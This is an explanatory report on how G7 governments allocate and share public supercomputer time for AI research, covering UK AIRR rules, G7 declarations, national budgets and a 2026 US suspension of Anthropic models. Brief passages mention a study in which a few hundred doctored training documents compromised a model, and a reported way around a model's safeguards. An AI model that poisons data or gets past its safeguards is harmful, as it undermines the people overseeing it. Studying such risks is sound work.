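# Compute sharing among G7 governments for AI research

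## What sharing compute means and who decides

The G7 is an informal group of seven large industrial democracies. Its governments pay for some of the world's biggest research supercomputers, and a few have begun to let one another's scientists use them for AI research. The G7's industry ministers discussed pooling computing power in March 2024, but the arrangements with detailed terms are either between two governments or run through the European Union. The United States and Japan set up their own partnership in June 2026, and Canada joined the EU's supercomputer network that October.

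In AI research, "compute" means computing hardware. The UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), a memorandum between the two countries, defines it to include processing power, memory, data storage and networking, assembled at scale for tasks beyond everyday computers. Networking matters as much as the chips because processors that train one model together have to exchange intermediate results constantly. A thousand chips spread across a thousand offices therefore can't replace a thousand in one hall. Chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the work, and their use is usually measured in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one GPU working for one hour. An allocation is a fixed amount of time on a machine awarded to a named project or institution.

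### How a researcher gets time

Academic scientists mostly apply for time on public computers much as they apply for grants, but winners receive computing hours instead of money. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers for AI, ran one such competition in the summer of 2026. The UK government's *AI open access call* gives the full rules.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, put out a call offering up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. UK-based applicants could ask for 50,000 to 1.4 million hours, to use over six or twelve months, in fields such as fusion energy, materials science and medical research. They had to make a scientific case and show that they had used GPUs before and could not get much further without more of them. UKRI then checks each application for eligibility and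 subject.

Applicants then peer-review one another's proposals. Each applicant scores up to five, and anyone who misses the reviewing deadline forfeits their own application. UKRI divides the reviewers into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down somebody else. The proposals fall into three tiers. The top tier has first claim on the hours, and a partial lottery among the middle tier decides who gets the rest. UKRI and the government's science department make the final decision.

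A successful applicant receives an offer letter with the terms and a link to the system, and accepts the terms by logging in. The login gives access to a project account, for which the project's lead is legally responsible. On Isambard-AI, the account provides GPU hours, some storage and the ability to invite other users, according to slides from ExCALIBUR (2024), a UK programme on supercomputing software. Without an agreement between governments, a scientist abroad would presumably have to join a British team's account as a guest.

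Other British calls have different rules. An independent panel of scientists and supercomputing specialists judged applications to the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), which opened in November 2025. For mid-sized awards under *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI expects applicants to have used a small award first. It releases the full hours only after a trial period in which a project shows that its plans work, for example by using 10,000 GPU hours. In another call, projects that have used over 90% of their hours can ask UKRI once for 50% more.

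Funders can also allocate compute hours without open competition. According to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, the funder sets aside 6 million GPU hours over three years for one group of research fellows and moves time between them according to need. A government could give a foreign partner time on its machine in much the same way, by reserving a block of hours and letting the partner divide it up.

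UKRI and the science department can pause anyone's access to the machine, including that of successful UK applicants, to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national requirements, though they promise as much notice as possible. Foreign users probably can't expect better terms.

### What a million GPU hours buys

The November 2025 call offered awards of 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU hours. The larger award is enough to run 1,000 GPUs continuously for about 42 days.

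Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. It could therefore supply at most roughly 47.7 million GPU hours a year (5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours). The million-hour award is about 2.1% of that, though the true share is somewhat higher because maintenance and idle time reduce the total. The project would finish in under eight days if it used the entire machine.

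This is a very large grant for a university group, but small compared with the computing used to train a leading commercial model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, uses rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour for the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, which would make the award worth about $2 million. It estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train, at a cost of $490 million. The hours are roughly comparable because the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) also describes Isambard-AI's processors as H100s. Training Grok 4 would have used 246 of the million-hour awards, or all of Isambard-AI for a little over five years. Epoch AI's estimate is rough because it relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI considers often vague.

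Grok 4 is also an extreme case. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps in which the industry measures training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that December, as reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. To turn operations into hours, one can rearrange a formula that Epoch AI uses for costs:

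GPU hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Epoch AI's formula uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a big training run, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million GPU hours. At the faster rate that the Grok 4 figures imply, they take about 49 million. Training a model at that ceiling would therefore occupy all of Isambard-AI for roughly 12 to 18 months. The ceiling covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have needed more.

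No public machine can be devoted to one customer like that. Isambard-AI took on close to 4,000 users in its first year. Their shares of the machine allow smaller-scale research, some of it quite important. Bristol's examples include a language model for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages, and a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in which a few hundred doctored documents in the training data were enough to compromise a model. Shared hours can support a lot of such work, but they would not get a G7 government far towards building its own rival to Grok.

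### Five things that governments call sharing

Exchanging know-how is the cheapest form of sharing, and it takes no computing hours away from domestic researchers. In their 2024 memorandum, the British and Canadian departments agreed to exchange information on training schemes and look for ways to cut computing's energy use. On access to machines, they committed only to "exploring opportunities", with no financial obligations and no legal force. Exchanging know-how is still useful because experience is scarce. Bristol's supercomputing centre went from nothing to about 35 people in two years, and a government about to build its first large AI machine would want to talk to them.

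Governments give up more when they exchange machine time. One government sets hours aside for another's researchers and usually wants the same in return, an arrangement known as reciprocal access. This appeals to most of the G7 because AI hardware is concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves under a fifth for everyone else. A swap can also give a country computing time while it builds its own machines, or give its scientists access to a type of machine it does not own. However, every call for time on Isambard-AI so far has drawn requests for more hours than were available, so giving time to visitors leaves less for British researchers. The amount of computing in a GPU hour also varies between machines. Britain's other AIRR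 machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs of a different design, so an hour on one of those is not equivalent to a GPU hour on Isambard-AI. Two governments that want a fair swap therefore need to agree how many hours on one machine equal an hour on the other.

Governments buy a machine together when it is too big for any one of them to buy alone. The British government will have spent over £350 million on Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030, according to UKRI, an amount one rich country can manage. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. It is nearly 130 times as powerful as Isambard-AI and could supply the million-hour award in under an hour and a half. If governments want anything close to that for public research, sharing the cost is the obvious way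 to get it. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, already buys smaller machines with pooled money. Joint buyers do have to agree on which country will house the machine.

Joint projects on each other's machines resemble a swap of hours except in who picks the science. Visiting researchers choose their own problems under a swap, while in a joint project the two governments or their laboratories choose the problem together, and mixed teams run the work on whichever machine suits it. Joint projects give ministers more say over the results and a shared goal to point to if asked why foreigners are using the national supercomputer. Britain and Canada named climate research and biomedicine as candidates for joint projects.

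Governments can also pool data. A model for a rare disease may need more patients than one country has, and a good dataset can be harder to get than the computing time to process it. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, says that researchers abroad envy the scale of health data in Britain's National Health Service. When an agreement ends, a government can return the computing time it lent to its own researchers, but it cannot reliably recall a dataset that has been copied. It can avoid this problem by keeping the data where it is and having foreign researchers work on it there, but that only works if patients trust the machine. Emma Hindley, a British official responsible for AIRR, gave this trust as a reason for having a secure national system, citing a project on Isambard-AI that uses sensitive blood-test data to study early Alzheimer's disease.

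### Why the G7 can announce a pool but cannot own one

The G7 countries are the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy. The European Union attends every summit but, as Malay Mail (2026) explains, does not count as one of the seven and never holds the presidency. The presidency rotates each year. Italy had it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The presiding country sets the broad priorities and, according to the Banque de France (2026), provides the resources for the group's work. The group has no founding treaty or common budget. According to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), it has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members".

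The G7 is not a legal entity, so it cannot sign the purchase contract for a shared supercomputer, own the hardware, employ the operators, pay for the electricity, or answer in court if patient records leak. Its leaders can promise a common pool of computing time in a communiqué, but each machine in the pool will still belong to the government or university that bought it. Keeping the promise then depends on seven separate administrations, and the G7 presidency passes each January to another country, which may have different priorities.

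When the G7 has wanted something lasting, its members have generally set up or backed a separate organisation. The French ministry credits the group with creating the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, both of which have their own staff and money. A jointly owned computing centre would need a similar body. Unlike the G7, the EU can create legal entities, such as EuroHPC, that sign contracts and own equipment.

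### What to ask of each arrangement

"Sharing" covers many arrangements, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one. An ordinary award on Isambard-AI is a useful baseline because it involves only Britain.

British taxpayers pay for the machine, and the winning team gets its hours free. Because British law treats free hours as a possible subsidy, the open access call lets them make up at most 35% to 70% of a small or medium-sized firm's eligible project costs, depending on the firm's size and the type of research, and the firm must fund the rest. When a country shares hours with another, its taxpayers support the other country's scientists, and perhaps its companies.

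Who may apply for shared compute and who ranks the applications are separate questions. A country might open its calls to a partner's researchers but have its own reviewers score the applications against its national priorities. Or it might give the partner a block of computing hours and let the partner choose who uses them. Both arrangements formally give access, but under the first the partner's researchers may win very little computing time.

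The laws that apply to shared compute depend partly on where the machine and the data are. Isambard-AI is in Bristol, so what happens on it is subject to British courts and data protection rules. A Canadian hospital that sent records there would have to follow Canadian rules on sending them abroad and British rules on handling them once they arrived.

McIntosh-Smith says that national control over AI computing stopped being optional once overseas suppliers began cutting off access to major commercial models without warning. A government that relies on a partner's supercomputer faces a similar risk. Under a non-binding memorandum, the host can end access at any time, whereas a contract or treaty can require it to give notice or let running projects finish.

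## What the G7 has agreed on computing since 2024

In March 2024 the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento. On the second day François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, told reporters that they had discussed how to "pool our resources together" and find joint ways to provide more computing power. His Italian counterpart, Adolfo Urso, had already said the group would work on joint AI investment, without giving details. Hemmadi (2024) reported both remarks in *G7 nations exploring cooperating on AI compute* and noted that a deal covering the whole G7 would appeal to Canada because chips and cloud services were expensive and in high demand, and the deal would bring in a lot of American hardware.

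A pool would need machines or GPU hours, a rule about who can apply for them, and a funder. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), which the ministers signed the same day, has none of these. The only computing it mentions is quantum computing. The ministers promised a report on how small firms take up AI, a toolkit for using AI in public services, and a contact group on semiconductors. They wanted companies to exchange know-how voluntarily. In an annex, they acknowledged that AI in public services needs infrastructure, but nobody committed to providing any. The declaration also omits Urso's joint investment. Computer Weekly's *G7 nations sign deal to harness AI potential* (2024) describes the same package and does not mention shared computers.

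Champagne had claimed only that ministers discussed the idea, and many ideas that ministers discuss never reach the final text. Computing power did come up in Verona in another context. According to Eco-Business' *G7 consensus reached on advancing AI for sustainable development*, the Italian presidency and the UN Development Programme wanted new partnerships with developing countries in areas including "democratising computing power".

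*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) lists 25 AI commitments from the leaders' summit in Apulia in June 2024. Only one mentions advanced computing, and it concerns making the benefits available to partner countries for their development. The G7 digital ministers met again at Cernobbio that October to follow up on their Trento meeting. They discussed AI in the public sector, digital government, digital identity and a code of conduct for AI developers, but not pooled computing (G7, 2024).

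### Kananaskis and Montréal, 2025

G7 leaders first addressed compute in substance in June 2025, at Kananaskis in Canada. In their statement on AI, the leaders of the G7 (2025) promised to keep investing in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, "including supporting access to compute and digital infrastructure". An annex, the AI Adoption Roadmap, adds that start-ups should get help with computing resources when they turn research into products.

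A government can keep both promises without giving foreign users access to its computers. Canada, for example, could meet its roadmap commitments by subsidising cloud computing for Canadian start-ups. The roadmap hardly mentions academic researchers, the main users of public supercomputers, except as a source of ideas for companies.

The leaders mentioned sharing access to AI once, when they offered to work with universities in developing countries "on mutually agreed terms". They agreed to share software among themselves. A new network of government AI specialists would compile a catalogue of open-source and other shareable tools for members to use in public services. Software is much easier to share than GPU hours because the giver keeps its own copy.

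The Kananaskis leaders also asked ministers to "explore strategic investments" in AI for the public sector, including digital infrastructure. That wording could cover a joint purchase. Six months later in Montréal, the G7 industry and digital ministers (2025) reported on the software catalogue and published guidance for small firms, but announced no joint purchase or exchange of computing time.

The G7 governments did compare budgets. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), lists what each member was doing. Canada listed C$925.6 million for domestic computing capacity, public supercomputers and AI in the public service. Britain listed over £1 billion for its AI Research Resource (AIRR), and Japan about $1.2 billion for a package that includes computing resources. The EU listed €200 billion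 of public and private investment.

These sums appear together under a G7 heading, but they are separate national budgets, and C$800 million of Canada's total came from funds the government had already set aside. None of the entries offers another member's researchers access to a machine. Britain's describes AIRR as free for academics, public bodies and small firms, but the calls for computing time on it are for applicants based in the UK. The American entry mentions exporting "the American AI tech stack", meaning the country's AI hardware and software, to its partners, which is a plan to sell computing abroad. Only Italy's list includes a programme to give foreigners computing power, and that programme serves African economies.

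Two other parts of the Montréal declaration come closer to what scientists would need. For quantum technologies, the ministers set up a trial working group and encouraged interested members to issue joint calls for projects. They also revived a group on research security, which is to write a common framework for international projects so that researchers and funders face more consistent rules. The ministers did not propose a joint call for AI projects, but one could use the same methods, with each country contributing hours on its own machine.

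### Paris and Evian, 2026

The digital ministers of the G7 met in Paris on 29 May 2026, under the French presidency, and mentioned computing power twice in their declaration (G7, 2026). They looked forward to a summit of competition authorities that would examine the markets for computing power, data, energy and talent. They also praised the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, an Italian initiative, for helping to expand computing in Africa. In addition, they favoured voluntary exchanges of research and good practice on reducing the energy used by AI models and hardware. Such exchanges are the only kind of sharing on computing that G7 members have offered one another.

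The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. At the closing *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron listed nine statements that they had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling. None was specifically about AI. In the main paragraph on AI, which is in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing how advanced AI might affect the economy, and asked the G7's cybersecurity experts to share more information. That paragraph does not mention compute, although Macron told reporters that "we all want computing capabilities and data centres".

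The same summit produced a much firmer agreement on critical minerals. Macron said the leaders' declaration on them came with 195 projects worth €64 billion in joint investment. The G7 has no such list of funded projects for computing, though its members can evidently assemble one without a common budget when they all want the same thing.

The members have different interests in computing. Most of the world's AI hardware is in the United States, so a shared pool without American hardware would be small, and Washington has been trying to get allies to buy American systems. Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, describes how the other members were moving away from reliance on American technology just before the Evian summit. On 3 June the European Commission proposed laws to reduce dependence on American technology companies, and a day later Canada published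 an AI strategy with public money for domestic infrastructure. The United States had also made clear that it opposed multilateral agreements that might weaken its industrial lead.

No G7 text from March 2024 to June 2026 creates a shared pool of computing. Members that wanted one another's computing time made arrangements outside the G7. Britain and Canada signed their own memorandum in January 2024, and Canada joined EuroHPC in October 2026.

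### Data Free Flow with Trust

The G7 has been more consistent about data. Its members endorsed "Data Free Flow with Trust" at Trento, Kananaskis, Montréal and Paris. Under this principle, data should cross borders freely as long as its suppliers can trust that it will be protected abroad.

At Trento, the ministers committed to building on what their existing data rules have in common so that the rules would eventually work together, but the members are not trying to write a single data law. They left much of the detail to an expert community at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that does a lot of the G7's technical work.

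At Montréal the ministers concentrated on privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow people to analyse data while revealing less of it, or none. For example, hospitals in Toronto and Tokyo could train a model on both sets of patient records without the records leaving either hospital. Each would train a copy on its own computers and send out only the adjustments to the model, which someone would then combine. Both hospitals would still need computing power, and they might need further protection because the adjustments can leak some information about patients. The ministers recognised that smaller organisations might need help with the cost and with judging how well such methods work. They also wanted regulators to be clearer about what they will accept.

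If Canadian and Japanese regulators accepted the same technique, the two hospitals could spend less time on legal negotiations. But the principle doesn't oblige a hospital or ministry to give researchers any dataset. The Paris ministers said it must respect laws on privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security, and that governments can still pursue "legitimate public policy objectives". A government could probably use that last phrase to keep almost any sensitive dataset in the country.

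At Evian, the leaders' call on cancer included a promise to encourage data sharing on childhood cancers, which is the closest the G7 has come to a joint research dataset. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders also agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models. Such data would help governments judge how models behave, rather than give scientists more training data.

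### Does the G7 keep its promises?

Kirton, of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, puts members' average compliance with AI commitments since 2018 at 92%, compared with 78% for G7 summit commitments on all subjects. He concludes that governments carry out at home the commitments their leaders make together.

The group starts by breaking each summit's texts into separate commitments. It then picks out a few as priorities, assesses how far the members have carried them out, and averages the results. By its count, leaders made 127 AI commitments between 2018 and 2025, although 22 of those concern quantum technology. The 92% rests on four of them:

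| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Support training and reskilling for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research results and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Rally partners around an open, human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |

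With so few cases, one score can change the average a lot. Without Charlevoix, the average would be 98%. The other three promises were also fairly easy to keep, since governments could meet them largely by holding discussions and supporting existing initiatives.

None of the four is about computing. As of December 2025, the group had not scored any AI commitment from Apulia or Kananaskis, the two summits where leaders mentioned computing. A score for the Kananaskis promise on compute for small firms wouldn't show much about sharing either, because a country could get the top score by spending money on its own companies.

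### The dispute over American models in June 2026

The G7's one serious argument about access in 2026 was over AI models. Anthropic, an American company, offered its new Mythos 5 model only to vetted institutions because it was so good at finding flaws in software. A related new model, Fable 5, was on general sale.

On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as the sender. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans on a shared cloud service, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. This was apparently the first time Washington had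 applied an export control to particular AI models. Earlier controls had covered the chips that run them.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company had a commercial interest in that view, but it had also seen a demonstration of the technique, and the government published no evidence against that view.

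The leaders arrived at Evian three days later. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised the ban with American officials, mainly Lutnick, and discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners". Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* cites diplomats who said that these could be countries or companies. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Macron told the Americans that nobody would buy their AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He expected progress within weeks, but the leaders left the scheme out of their joint statement.

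Even under a generous version of the scheme, a trusted partner could only have used a finished model on machines that Anthropic owns or rents. It would not have received GPU hours on a supercomputer to train its own model or run a climate simulation. Likewise, a million hours on Isambard-AI do not give a scientist access to Mythos. But the dispute showed that the US government was prepared to cut off users in every allied country within hours, so foreign researchers using an American public supercomputer would have good reason to consider the risk of losing access too.

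On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", the phrase used at Evian, but the recipients were American. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (Business Times, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and institutions. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again worldwide by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

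Ordinary customers abroad had Fable back, which removed the most urgent reason for a scheme. Access to Mythos stayed uncertain. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 only in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed it, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute did not get 5.1 either, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), although it had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

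The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which cites Politico. The institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Allies were getting access one model at a time, much as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) had predicted in July, when it said they would count as trusted partners "only in some cases". No G7 government appears to have announced a general scheme with rules for joining.

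By autumn the talks had moved on to safety. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international body for testing models with his G7 counterparts, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. France wanted a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026) reports that the digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of minors. The United States would not join the other six in a common text, so France could publish only a statement in its own name as chair. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) quotes the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, as saying the United States wanted to wait for its own assessment. An American official objected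 that the plan was vague and would create needless bureaucracy.

Macron then acted outside the G7, and on 9 November governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined him in calling for independent testing and better incident reporting, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). France still planned to bring its proposal for a high-level group back to the G7 in December, in the last weeks of its presidency.

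## What each G7 country builds for itself

G7 governments spend far more on their own supercomputers than on sharing them. The computing capacity a country owns affects what it can offer a partner and how much it needs from one.

| Country | Lead bodies | Public money | Main machines | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade; UKRI | Over £1 billion for AIRR, 2025–2030; up to £750 million for Edinburgh | Isambard-AI, Dawn; Edinburgh machine planned for 2027 | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s and 1,024 Intel GPUs (June 2026) |
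| Canada | ISED; Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Up to C$890 million over seven years from 2026–27 | University clusters such as Fir (2025); new machine awaiting a builder | Equal to about 1,600 H100s (2025–26) |
| United States | Department of Energy; National Science Foundation | About $600 million for Frontier (2022) | Frontier, Aurora; Solstice planned | About 38,000 AMD GPUs in Frontier, 64,000 Intel GPUs in Aurora; 100,000 Nvidia GPUs planned for Solstice |
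| Japan | RIKEN; AIST | ¥178 billion for AI research, skills and computing (2025) | Fugaku (2021), ABCI 3.0 (2025); FugakuNEXT planned for about 2030 | 158,976 processors in Fugaku, no GPUs; 6,128 Nvidia H200s in ABCI 3.0 |
| France | GENCI; CNRS | About €40 million for the latest extension of Jean Zay | Jean Zay (extended 2024–25); Alice Recoque planned | 1,456 Nvidia H100s, plus older GPUs |
| Germany | Gauss Centre for Supercomputing | About €500 million for JUPITER, including running costs | JUPITER (2025) | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s |
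| Italy | CINECA | About €240 million for Leonardo | Leonardo (2022) | About 13,800 Nvidia A100s |

Some of these sums pay for one machine and others for a programme lasting years, so they can't be used to rank the countries. The chip counts are a better guide, although a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use the same model of chip, and JUPITER has more than four times as many.

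EuroHPC paid about half the cost of JUPITER and Leonardo. That may be why France and Italy listed no spending on domestic supercomputers when ISED collected the G7's AI budgets in 2025. Germany gave a single figure, over €3.5 billion since 2018, for research, skills, commercialisation and infrastructure.

Japan's Fugaku was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, but its designers built it for scientific simulation. Researchers have used it to train a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. ABCI 3.0, which the research institute AIST runs, suits most AI work better.

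### Britain's plan for 2030

The UK government promised in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) to expand AIRR from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations per second, and "AI" means the calculations are done at low precision, which is faster. Isambard-AI peaks at only about 5.4 exaFLOPS at the higher precision used for the training estimates for Grok 4.

Yearly spending on AIRR should pass £300 million in 2029. The government plans to buy more supercomputers and rent some cloud computing, and it may let private companies build and operate part of the system.

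Some of the expansion has begun. In January 2026 ministers announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold, using AMD chips, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). UKRI is also spending £76 million on four smaller national machines. One of them, Cirrus in Edinburgh, has no GPUs because many scientific calculations run well on ordinary processors.

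Edinburgh will also house the next national supercomputer, which will handle both simulation and AI. It should be 50 times as powerful as the machine it replaces, according to the University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower*. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a long political argument over whether ministers had really allocated any money for it.

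The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's first phase for the government and called the speed of its set-up "remarkable". Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects on AIRR. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, though they were judging their own work.

London Economics also found that capacity was enough to meet demand in this early period, which is hard to reconcile with Bristol's account that every call was oversubscribed. The firm did find that demand was starting to strain capacity as more groups gained access, especially start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund.

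National supercomputers fall quickly in the world rankings, so a government that wants to stay near the top has to keep buying new ones. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

### Why Canada's supercomputer has three prices

Reports have put the cost of Canada's planned AI supercomputer at C$700 million, C$890 million and C$925.6 million. The differences come from two budgets and a change in what the figure covers.

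Ottawa announced the supercomputer in its April 2024 budget with C$705 million, according to The Logic. The November 2025 budget raised the programme's funding to C$925.6 million (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers*). A month later, *Canada's supercomputer is for Canadian research and development first, says AI Minister* (Osman, 2025) still gave the outdated price of C$700 million.

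The government is offering the builder up to C$890 million to design, build and run the machine over seven fiscal years, according to ISED's *Program guide*. BetaKit used the same figure in October 2026, so the apparent jump of C$190 million since December 2025 was not a new increase.

That leaves C$35.6 million. ISED will choose a separate organisation to provide user support and training, and bidders had to leave those costs out of their bids, according to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ*. Some of the remaining money probably pays for that support and training, though the budget line also covers AI in the public service.

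Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, expects to name the machine's builder early in 2027, and ISED wants substantial service within 18 months of signing the contract. Canadian researchers are therefore unlikely to get much use from it before the middle of 2028. Parliament also has to approve the money, and ISED warned bidders that prices for advanced GPUs had risen significantly.

For now, researchers rely on the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which is federally funded and coordinates university machines. The Alliance had 19,475 "reference GPU units" to award for one year in its 2025–26 competition (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). An H100 counts as about 12 units, so the pool equals roughly 1,600 H100s, less than a third of Isambard-AI. The Alliance serves more than 20,000 researchers. Hemmadi notes that none of the world's 50 most powerful supercomputers was in Canada in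 November 2025. Fir, at Simon Fraser University, ranked 78th.

For the interim, ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* also includes a smaller secure facility where government and industry can do research, including for national security, and up to C$200 million to expand existing public machines.

### Who may apply

Eligibility for Britain's AIRR supercomputers depends on where applicants work, not on their nationality. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. In the November 2025 call for AI in science, applicants also had to be based in the UK for the whole project, so a Canadian working at Bristol could apply but a British scientist working in Toronto could not. Teams with partners abroad must meet UKRI's due diligence expectations.

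Companies must be registered in the UK. Firms of any size can request up to 10,000 GPU hours through the Gateway route, which is meant for first-time users and tests. Small and medium-sized firms developing AI products can get up to 20,000 through Rapid Access. Both awards last three months. Start-ups can get larger awards through Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, but only a small number of companies that do substantial AI research in Britain and that the fund considers strategically important can receive them.

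The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* requires everyone who leads or co-leads an application to the Alliance's main competition to be a faculty member at a Canadian academic institution. Canadian institutions will have to control who gets access to the new supercomputer and for what purpose. That doesn't exclude foreigners, and ISED lists work on international projects among the activities it will fund. Solomon has said that Canadian research comes first, but he is open to linking the machine to the European network.

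The operator of the Canadian machine may sell time to companies if it spends the income on expanding the system. Smaller firms can also get help buying time elsewhere. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* reports that the government covers up to half of a firm's cloud computing bill, or up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned. Ottawa had expected a couple of hundred firms to ask for help, but about 1,500 did, and it has since increased the fund from C$300 million to C$1 billion.

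The United States is unusually open with some of its most powerful supercomputers. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply for time on Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois through the Department of Energy's INCITE programme (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). They don't need an American partner or a grant from the department. INCITE distributes up to about 60% of the time on these machines.

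Outside scientists review each proposal's merit, and computing staff apply the harder test of whether its software can make good use of a very large machine. A project that needs only a few dozen GPUs has little chance of being selected. Successful applicants receive computing time for a year at a time, for up to three years, and pay nothing if they publish their results. Foreign users must also pass the host laboratory's security checks before they can log in.

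Under the rules for the 2026 awards, INCITE requires nothing in return from an applicant's government. This makes it more generous than an exchange of computing time between governments, but no agreement stops the US government from narrowing it. Other parts of the American system are less open. The Department of Energy keeps up to 30% of the time on Frontier and Aurora for a separate competition tied to its own priorities, and laboratory directors award the time left after INCITE and that competition.

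The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024 for researchers and teachers at US institutions. It combines time on government machines with cloud credits, models and data from companies. Small American firms can also apply if they already have a federal research grant. A French university could compete for time on Aurora but not for NAIRR's much smaller awards.

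It isn't clear that INCITE will cover the next American machines, Solstice and the smaller Equinox. Both are still at an early stage, according to *Genesis Mission*, a page from the Argonne laboratory's computing centre (ALCF). The department is building them with Nvidia and Oracle under public-private partnerships, and those companies may want a share of the computing time.

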